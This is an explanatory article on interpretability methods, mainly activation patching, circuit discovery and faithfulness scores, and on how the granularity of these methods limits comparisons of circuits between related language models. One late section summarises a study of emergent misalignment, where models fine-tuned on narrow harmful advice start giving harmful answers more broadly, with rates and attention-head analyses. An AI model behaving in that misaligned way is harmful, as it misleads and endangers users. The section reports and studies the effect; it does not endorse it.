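# How the granularity of interpretability methods limits what can be concluded about circuits behind subtle differences between models

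## What is being compared when two models' circuits are compared?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input) and weights (the numbers it learns during training), as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of the work on language models consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that reproduces most of its performance on one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

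Researchers also use circuits to explain differences in behaviour between two models, such as a model before and after further training or two sizes of the same design. They find the circuit for the behaviour in each model and compare the two. The result depends heavily on how finely they divided the models beforehand. The smallest parts are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers, and a good deal of computation happens inside each one.

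### A transformer as a graph

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes them as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own.

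A layer has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs: it determines which positions to take information from, and what to copy from them and in what form. In the second stage, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back to the original size. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes attention mainly as routing and combining information across positions, and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

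Written as an equation, with h₀ for the token's initial vector, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L).

Each attention term is a sum over heads, so the final vector is the initial vector plus one contribution from every head and every MLP layer. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which for a given input multiplies the contributions by a common factor.) The model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

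The sum lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, meaning a whole attention head or a whole MLP layer, and each edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A component's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so it has an edge from each of them, including those many layers back. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began. The number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads, and has little to do with the number of weights. In the Pythia family of research models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges for the model with 410 million parameters and only 10,009 for the one with a billion, which has fewer layers and heads. A circuit that takes up 5%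 of the edges therefore has about 4,000 edges in the smaller model and about 500 in the larger one.

### Activation patching

Researchers intervene on a model's parts to find out which ones matter. In activation patching, they replace a part's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measure the change in output. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a name-copying task. Given "When Mary and John left the shop, John gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Mary". Activation patching takes three runs.

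1. In the clean run, the model processes this prompt while the researcher stores the activations of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a near-copy with a different right answer: "When Mary and John left the shop, Mary gave the keys to". Now the answer is "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run.

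If the model's output shifts back towards "Mary", that component carries information that affects the choice of name. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component.

The usual measure of leaning is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it because components add to the residual stream, so each adds some amount to the logit difference. Probability distorts those amounts, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy changes only when the answer to some prompt switches between wrong and right. However, a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

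Raw logit differences are hard to compare, so researchers put them on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching one head. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so patching the head restored three quarters of the lost preference for "Mary". A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means full restoration. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that scores can also fall outside this range.

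A common scale matters more when comparing two models, because different models often have different absolute logit scales, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes. If a second model's three values are 6, −6 and 3, its score is also 0.75, even though it favors "Mary" twice as strongly. Dividing removes the difference in scale, but that difference may have been a real one between the models.

Patching can be done in two directions. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is enough to bring the behaviour back. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the part. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and they illustrate this with two hypothetical circuits. In the first, component C responds only when both A and B are active. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still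 corrupted, whereas corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. In the second, C responds when either A or B is active. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect because B still activates C. Real models contain arrangements of the second kind, such as backup heads that do little until a researcher disables the head they duplicate. A comparison that patches in only one direction could therefore miss a part in one model that it finds in the other.

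The choice of corrupted prompt also limits the result, because a patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping one name for another reveals the parts of the model that track names, but not the parts that make it expect a name in that position. The method of corruption matters too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, located factual recall in GPT-2 XL both by adding random noise to the key words and by swapping them for similar words. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. Anyone comparing two models has to keep all these choices the same for both.

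In everything so far, both activations come from the same model. Cross-model activation patching takes the replacement from another model given the same input.

### From scores to a circuit

Patching tens of thousands of edges by hand is impractical, so researchers have automated the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that starts with the whole graph and prunes it, working from the output back towards the input. At each node, it puts the corrupted activation on one incoming edge at a time and measures how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model, using KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently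 before testing the next one. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

Testing edges one by one takes many runs of the model. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces the tests with an estimate from calculus. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output between the clean and corrupted runs by the gradient of the loss at v's input, that is, by how steeply the model's error changes there:

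estimated effect = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient at v's input).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all edges at once. If the gradient is near zero at the clean input but steep a little further on, an edge gets a score near zero even though corrupting it would change the output. Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. They found five points sufficient. The researcher then keeps the highest-ranked edges or adds edges greedily from the ranking.

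ACDC evaluates each edge given the edges it has already removed, while EAP-IG scores each edge separately. Makou and colleagues used both methods to find circuits of equal size for a token-copying task. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. They suggest that EAP-IG did worse partly because edges with high individual scores may not join into a working path.

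That comparison depends on faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit running alone matches the full model. Running a circuit alone means running the whole model on the clean prompt, with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted activation. Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean inputs, and b′ is the full model's performance on corrupted ones. With the earlier logit differences of 3 and −3, a circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4 / 6, or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and keep at least 85% of performance.

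A faithful circuit need not be complete or as small as possible. It can omit parts that work against the behaviour in the full model, and Hanna and colleagues note that many different circuits may be equally faithful. So when researchers write about "the" circuit for a task, they mean one subgraph that passed a test, found with one method at one setting. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a circuit depends on the method.

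### Levels of granularity

Granularity is the size of the smallest part that a method can change or compare. Conmy and colleagues choose the granularity before they start patching, because it determines what the nodes of the graph are. The table lists the levels of granularity that recur in this research.

| Level | Smallest part a researcher can change | What remains joined together |
|---|---|---|
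| Layer | The residual stream at one depth, or everything one layer adds to it | The contributions of the separate heads and the MLP layer |
| Component | The output of one attention head or one MLP layer | All the signals in that output, and all the places it goes |
| Connection | One component's output as it enters one later component | All the signals that travel along that connection |
| Subspace | The part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen set of directions | Any properties of the input that share those directions |
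| Feature | One direction, usually learned, that stands for one property of the input | Whatever the learning procedure merged or missed |
| Neuron | One unit in the middle of an MLP layer | Unrelated properties to which the same neuron responds |
| Weight | One number in one of the model's matrices | Nothing |

The order is only roughly by size. Patching a single connection (path patching) limits where the whole signal goes, whereas patching a subspace divides the signal itself. Both refinements make sense because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the residual stream, so different components can exchange different information in different subspaces without interfering. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes circuits as sets of nodes, as sets of edges, and, combining the two refinements,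 as sets of edges each paired with the direction that carries the signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) compares patching whole components with patching a single direction on the IOI task.

Finding features requires a sparse dictionary, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active directions. Neurons are already part of the model, but Barez and colleagues explain that they are awkward units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties.

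Comparing the weights of two models is difficult because models with the same behaviour can differ in nearly all their individual weights. Elhage and colleagues show that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

The number of parts grows very quickly down the table. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, *CircuitKIT* (2026) lists 528 components and 1,179,648 units at the neuron level. It also reports that EAP-IG circuits for the IOI task, each keeping 70% of the units, got a perfect patching score at both levels. This result comes from one model and one random seed, but it suggests that researchers can't use a good score to choose which level to work at.

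The level of analysis still changes the findings. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models on six tasks, once from components and once from MLP neurons. For each prompt, they kept the top-scoring 10% of units and measured the share of those units that were kept for at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. The component circuits therefore looked stable, but they were also nearly the same for every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but inconsistent from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task and neurons too fine to describe the task in general. If component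 circuits barely differ between addition and name-copying within one model, finding matching component circuits in two models is weak evidence that they copy names in the same way.

### Three kinds of difference

Two models can differ in what they compute in at least three ways, which can be illustrated with an invented pair of models. Suppose the reference model solves the name-copying task with two intermediate quantities: whether a name has already appeared twice, and whether it is the subject of the main clause. The model lowers a name's logit by 2 if the name is repeated and by 1 if it is the subject. In "When Mary and John left the shop, John gave the keys to", John is both, so the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John".

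Two models have a **weighting difference** when they compute the same intermediate quantities but combine them with different strengths. For example, if the second model lowers a repeated name's score by 1.5 instead of 2, "Mary" now leads by 2.5, but the same description of the method still fits both models.

In a **context-dependent difference**, two models perform the same computation on some inputs and different computations on others. For example, the second model might match the reference exactly on short prompts but fail to detect the repetition when a long aside separates the two mentions of John. On those prompts it uses only the grammatical subject, and the lead shrinks to 1.

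A **mechanism difference** means that two models compute different intermediate quantities, or combine them by a different rule. The second model might lower a name's logit by 3 only if the name is both repeated and the subject. On the ordinary prompt, "Mary" would lead by 3, as in the reference model. The two rules give different results on "When Mary and John left the shop, the keys went from John to", where John is repeated but is not the subject. A model that favoured whichever name came first would also differ in mechanism, because it would not compute whether a name is repeated.

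| Second model | Ordinary prompt | Long aside between the two mentions | Repeated name is not the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighting difference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Context-dependent difference | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mechanism difference | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each number is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The kinds of difference overlap somewhat. A different rule, like a context-dependent difference, changes the output only on certain inputs, so someone who tested only ordinary prompts would miss both.

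Suppose a researcher has only an accuracy figure for each model. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which "Mary" has the lead, and in a real model many small influences change the size of that lead from prompt to prompt. If this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 logits, the reference model, whose average lead is 3, is right on about 95% of ordinary prompts. The model with weaker weighting, whose average lead is 2.5, is right on about 92%, a gap of roughly 3.5 percentage points spread across the whole test. The context-dependent model falls to 71% on prompts with a long aside, and if one prompt in seven has such an aside, its overall gap is also about 3.5 points. The model with the different rule can only guess when the repeated name is not the subject, while the reference model still gets about 87% of those prompts right. If a little over 9% of the test prompts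 are of that kind, this model's overall gap is again about 3.5 points.

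## What have comparisons of whole components concluded about pairs of models?

Most circuit comparisons pair a model with a fine-tuned version of itself (one trained further on new data), because the layers and heads of the two correspond one to one. The most common conclusion is that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit the model already had. Other studies report that new heads join the circuit after fine-tuning, and comparisons between separately trained models sometimes find that the models use components in different places for the same task.

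### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines why training a model on arithmetic makes it better at an unrelated task, entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, gets 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on user conversations, gets 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, both get 82%. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights, and FLoat-7B was fine-tuned without it.

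Prakash and colleagues first found the circuit in Llama-7B, using path patching to work backwards from the output. They collected 90 heads and dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. They did not search the MLP layers and simply kept all of them. The heads fall into four groups:

- 5 structure readers, which gather information where the box's label first appears
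- 20 position detectors, which work out where in the list the right object is
- 7 position transmitters, which move that position to the end of the prompt
- 40 value fetchers, which look at that position and copy the object.

They then ran the same 72 heads in the three fine-tuned models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy, without the baseline that Hanna and colleagues subtract.

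| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72-head circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (no LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right, so these heads clearly matter in all four models.

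A matching list of heads doesn't show what the heads do, and Prakash and colleagues tested that separately by patching between prompts. Suppose the first prompt puts an apple, a cup and a book in Boxes A, B and C, followed by a question about Box A. The second prompt has different objects in different boxes, and the question is about the third box. If a group of heads carries position, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "book", the third object in the first prompt. If the group carries the object itself, the model should name an object from the second prompt. In all four models, the value fetchers carried the object, while the position detectors and transmitters carried position. The test showed no clear role for the structure readers, which are named for where they attend.

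This experiment could have revealed a broad difference in mechanism. If Goat had tracked box labels where Llama tracked positions, the patched answers would have differed. But it could have missed a narrower difference, because Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what the position signal encodes. They suspect that the model counts object-box pairs from the start of the prompt and also registers how the prompt relates the objects to the boxes. Two models could count differently and still pass the same test. The accuracy figures also average over hundreds of prompts, so they would not show a difference that depends on context, such as an improvement limited to boxes late in the list.

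### Faithfulness and the share of a difference explained

A faithfulness of 0.89 seems to mean that the shared circuit accounts for most of what Goat does. It does, but most of what Goat does Llama could already do. The difference to explain is the gain from 0.66 to 0.82, which is 0.16. The 72 heads score 0.66 in Llama and 0.73 in Goat, a gain of 0.07. As a formula, for models A and B,

share explained = (circuit in B − circuit in A) / (full B − full A).

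For Goat, the share is 0.07 / 0.16, or 44%. The remaining 0.09 appears only when the other heads are working normally. For FLoat, the share is 0.06 / 0.16, or 38%. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that these two models need additional components to reach their full performance.

Faithfulness obscures this because it would have been 0.80 even if fine-tuning had not improved the 72 heads at all. They would still have scored 0.66 in Goat, and 0.66 / 0.82 is 0.80. Only the range from 0.80 to 1.00 reflects the gain, and 0.89 is a little under halfway along it.

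The range shrinks as the two models get closer. Suppose two models have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.81, and a circuit scores 0.80 in both. The circuit explains none of the difference, yet its faithfulness in the better model is 0.80 / 0.81, or 0.988. When the difference in behaviour is subtle, a circuit can therefore have a nearly perfect faithfulness score without explaining any of that difference.

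Another weakness of the share explained is that it depends on which circuit the researcher uses. Prakash and colleagues also found a circuit in Goat itself, with 175 heads. It scores 0.81 in Goat and 0.77 in Llama, well above the 0.66 that Llama scores with all its heads. With this circuit, the share explained is 0.04 / 0.16, or 25%. Prakash and colleagues suggest that Llama contains heads that work against the right answer, and that averaging them out helps. If so, some of Goat's improvement may come from fine-tuning having reduced those heads' influence, which would be a weighting difference outside both circuits.

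### Patching activations from one model into another

To find where the improvement arises, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Goat and Llama the same prompt, stored the outputs of a group of heads in Goat, and ran Llama with those outputs in place of its own. They did the same with FLoat. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially.

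Copying activations from one model into another requires both models to represent information along the same directions. A model and its fine-tuned version usually do, though Prakash and colleagues note that fine-tuning could have changed the directions. There is no reason to expect the directions to match in two models trained separately, since a model with a rotated residual stream can produce the same behaviour. An activation copied from an unrelated model could therefore be meaningless in the model that receives it.

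Prakash and colleagues conclude that the value fetchers in the fine-tuned models hold a better representation of the right object. That may be true without the value fetchers themselves having changed. A head's output depends on its own weights and on its input, and every earlier layer contributes to the input. Write h_G and h_L for what the head computes in Goat and in Llama, and x_G and x_L for what it receives in each. The difference between the two outputs is then

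h_G(x_G) − h_L(x_L) = [h_G(x_G) − h_L(x_G)] + [h_L(x_G) − h_L(x_L)].

The first bracket is the effect of the head's changed weights, and the second is the effect of its changed input. Patching the activation inserts both effects together. If only the position detectors in Goat had improved, the value fetchers would still attend to the right object more reliably, and patching their activations into Llama would still improve its performance.

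A later patch includes the effects of more earlier changes. Replacing Llama's entire residual stream after the last layer with Goat's would reproduce Goat's answers almost exactly, wherever the improvement came from, because only the final conversion to logits would remain. The value fetchers are the last step in the circuit, so full recovery there is little evidence of where training made the change. The result for the position transmitters is more informative. They feed the value fetchers, so some of the gain was probably present before the last step. Separating changes in a head from changes in its input requires weight patching, which moves the head's weights from one model to the other without changing its input.

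### When a part counts as new

Goat's circuit has 103 more heads than Llama's. Prakash and colleagues found that the additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones, so they describe the change as an enhancement. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) made a similar observation in *Thinking Sparks!*, but argue that training a model to reason produces new, specialised heads.

Park and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with models of the same family trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They used EAP-IG to find each model's circuit for competition mathematics, and called a head "emergent" if it was in the circuit of a model trained on these solutions but not in the original model's circuit. The circuits found after this training kept about two thirds of the original's heads and included a substantial number of others.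 Park and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. Training on worked solutions added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added fewer heads, and these joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

A head can become "emergent" in this sense without doing anything new. Park and colleagues kept the top 5,000 edges and then removed the weaker ones. If a head's edges were just below the cutoff in the original model, a small increase in their strength is enough to bring the head into the circuit, so a difference in weighting can look like a new component.

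The prompts are a bigger problem, because the comparison changed the inputs along with the model. For the original model, the clean prompt contained an answer in that model's style, such as "To determine the…", and the corrupted prompt contained one in the reasoning model's style, such as "Okay, so I have this problem…". For the reasoning model, these were swapped. Another experiment in the paper shows that the input alone can change the circuit. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode that the user can switch off through the prompt template. With the mode off, the circuit contained many heads that were absent with it on, although the weights were identical.

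Turning off the emergent heads produced mixed evidence about whether they matter. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, setting 5 to 10 of them to zero lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the 2025 exam, the score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. On two other tests, removing heads found only in the original model's circuit did more damage than removing the emergent heads. It lowered the score on AMC, an easier competition, from 66.2% to 53.0%, compared with 59.0% for the emergent heads. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 18.6% to 12.1%, compared with 17.1% for the emergent heads. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores.

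Park and colleagues came closest to testing for a weighting difference by changing the strength, in the original model, of heads that had emerged during reinforcement learning. The original model scored 56 on MATH, a mathematics test. Multiplying the outputs of one set of these heads by 1.3 raised the score to 60, and halving them raised it to 63. If the trained model were better at MATH simply because it used these heads more strongly, halving their outputs should have lowered the score.

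A cutoff also affects the comparison by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which studies anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. They used 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number. They subtracted the logit of the answer matching the anchor from the logit of the correct answer, and measured how much the anchor changed this difference.

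Owusu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. They used edges because edge circuits recovered the effect much better than circuits of whole components. With the same scoring method, faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes was 0.92–0.97 for edges and 0.60–0.71 for components. In every comparison, the original and instruction-tuned models shared 64–66% of their top 5% of edges. As a transfer test, they then ran each model with the circuit found in its counterpart.

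| Model running the circuit | Low anchor, own circuit | Low anchor, counterpart's circuit | High anchor, own circuit | High anchor, counterpart's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The numbers are faithfulness scores, and a score above 1 means that the circuit produced more than the full effect. The shared fraction of edges hardly varies, but transfer scores range from 0.17 to 1.86. A summary over all circuit sizes hides this variation, because large circuits from either model include most of the edges that matter. For Qwen2.5-7B on low anchors, using its counterpart's circuit instead of its own lowers the summary score only from 0.97 to 0.91, but lowers the score at the 5% circuit size from 0.92 to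 0.29.

Low and high anchors are different contexts, so this design could detect one kind of context-dependent difference, and the results suggest there is one. The circuit from the instruction-tuned Qwen works in the original model for high anchors but mostly fails for low ones, so someone who tested only high anchors would have concluded that the two pathways were interchangeable. The failure might mean that the two models compute something different for low anchors, or that a few edges both models use fell below the 5% cutoff in one of them.

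The most obvious difference between the two Qwen models is the strength of the anchoring effect. A low anchor shifted the logit difference by 1.28 in the original model and 3.69 in the instruction-tuned one, and a high anchor shifted it by 2.29 and 7.10. By this measure, instruction tuning roughly tripled the anchor's effect. The design could not have detected this increase because faithfulness divides by each model's own effect.

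### Shared location and shared function

Two circuits can match in location (the same heads are involved) or in function (the heads do the same job), and neither implies the other. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over training and found that the heads responsible for a job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Conversely, Li and Subramani found nearly the same components in circuits for unrelated tasks.

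Heads in models of different designs don't correspond by number, so they can only be compared by function. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, made this comparison in six models, using prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which every model gets right at least 98% of the time. They corrupted the prompts by swapping the two numbers, and patched each head's output at the last position. The table gives the three highest scores in each model, on the scale where 1 means full restoration.

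| Model | Highest head | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads produce the "greater than" signal, while in Llama and Gemma (Google's open model family) the signal appears earlier and is spread over many parts. The head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's highest-scoring head stands out more from the rest than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so patching heads alone would have grouped Llama with the Qwen models.

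Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, shows a difference between Llama and the Qwen models in the residual stream. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" are mixed together along the top two directions just before the important layer and separate after it. In Llama, they are already separate at layer 13, two layers before the highest-scoring head, so that head is probably passing on a signal that already exists. This is evidence that the mechanisms differ in a broad sense, but a Qwen model could also carry the answer before the important layer, along a direction that varies less than the top two.

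The agreement within the Qwen family is also weaker than it first appears. In the two smallest models, an earlier head feeds both of the important heads, which suggests that the circuits have the same layout, with heads in different positions. But the strongest connection that Bhardia and colleagues measured by path patching scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. They did not run path patching on Llama or Gemma because no small group of heads stood out as a target, and they accept that those models may have a circuit in a form their methods could not isolate.

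Comparisons can test both location and function when the models are fine-tuned versions of one original. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested both for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts behaving harmfully in others. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each version, they found a direction associated with misalignment by averaging the difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They used cross-model activation patching to copy one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards that direction.

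Of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three models. The full rankings agreed less closely, with rank correlations of 0.46 between medical and finance, 0.58 between medical and sports, and 0.60 between finance and sports (1 means identical order). Patching the top five heads together on ten other prompts produced a shift equal to 22% of the full shift in the medical model, 48% in the finance model and 52% in the sports model.

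Haseeb and Tahir replaced the activations of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's, then measured how often its answers were misaligned. The rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. This test removes a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, so it comes closer than a faithfulness score to measuring how much of the difference between the models the heads explain. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained after its top heads' activations were replaced.

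For function, they swapped activations at the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. Both models read the same fixed answers, and the measure was how strongly the receiving model preferred the misaligned answer to the aligned one. The transfer ratio is

(preference with donor's activations − preference with original's) / (preference with own activations − preference with original's).

A ratio of 1 means that the donor's activations work as well as the receiving model's own. The six ratios, averaged over nine prompts (eight when the finance model received the activations), ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The lowest, for the medical model's activations in the finance model, was the only one whose 95% interval (0.42 to 0.81) excluded 1.

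Ratios don't show how large the effects are, but the average preferences that Haseeb and Tahir report are enough to calculate their size. Each number below is the rise in preference for the misaligned answer compared with using the original model's activations at the three heads.

| Source of the activations | In the medical model | In the finance model | In the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
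| Finance | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sports | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Medical and finance activations have the same effect in the medical model, but in the finance model the medical activations have a little over half the effect of the finance activations. If the heads carried the same signal at different strengths, and later layers only scaled it, the medical activations would be weaker by the same proportion in every model. So something besides the strength of the heads' output seems to differ, perhaps the content of the signal or how later layers use it. Whole-head patching cannot distinguish these possibilities. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their results do not establish identical computations, and that a patched head also carries differences from earlier layers.

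The evidence for shared function is also weak. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers. All three models also started from the same weights, so training may well have recruited a head that already suited the task each time. On single prompts, the transfer ratios ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The highest came from a prompt on which the model's own heads made a difference of only about 0.02, so even a tiny change produced a large ratio. The lowest came from putting medical activations in the sports model, a pairing whose average of 0.83 looks like fairly good agreement. The medical activations had almost no effect on that prompt, but on another they had one and a half times the effect of the sports model's own. A context-dependent difference would produce this variation, but with only one pair of answers per prompt, the wording of those answers could explain it just as easily.

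## Can patching whole components detect a small difference in weighting?

Patching can detect a small difference in weighting if the researcher keeps the size of each component's effect and measures it on enough prompts. It can't if the researcher uses those sizes only to decide which components belong to the circuit, because two models that weight the same components differently can end up with the same list.

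### Two heads with different weights

Suppose two attention heads do all the work of choosing "Mary" over "John". Head A responds to the repeated name and head B to the grammatical subject. In the first model, A adds 2.0 to the logit difference and B adds 1.0. In the second, A adds 1.8 and B adds 1.2. The corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, so in both models the logit difference is 0 in the corrupted run and 3.0 in the clean run. Restoring one head at a time gives these scores:

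| Head | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.60 | 0.067 |
| B | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 | 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.40 | 0.067 |

The two models behave identically on ordinary prompts, since both totals are 3.0. They differ when only one head has anything to respond to. For example, when the repeated name is not the subject, "Mary" leads by 2.0 in the first model and 1.8 in the second.

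Whether a small gap in scores looks like a difference between the circuits depends on the threshold for including a head. A researcher who keeps every head that scores above 0.1, or above any other threshold below 0.33, finds a circuit of A and B in both models and concludes that the circuits are identical. With a threshold between 0.33 and 0.40, only the second model's circuit includes B, so B looks like a new component and the gap looks like a difference in mechanism.

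If the researcher keeps the scores, detecting the gap is a matter of sample size. The number of prompts needed is roughly

n = 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²,

where d is the gap, s is the standard deviation of the scores from prompt to prompt, and r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

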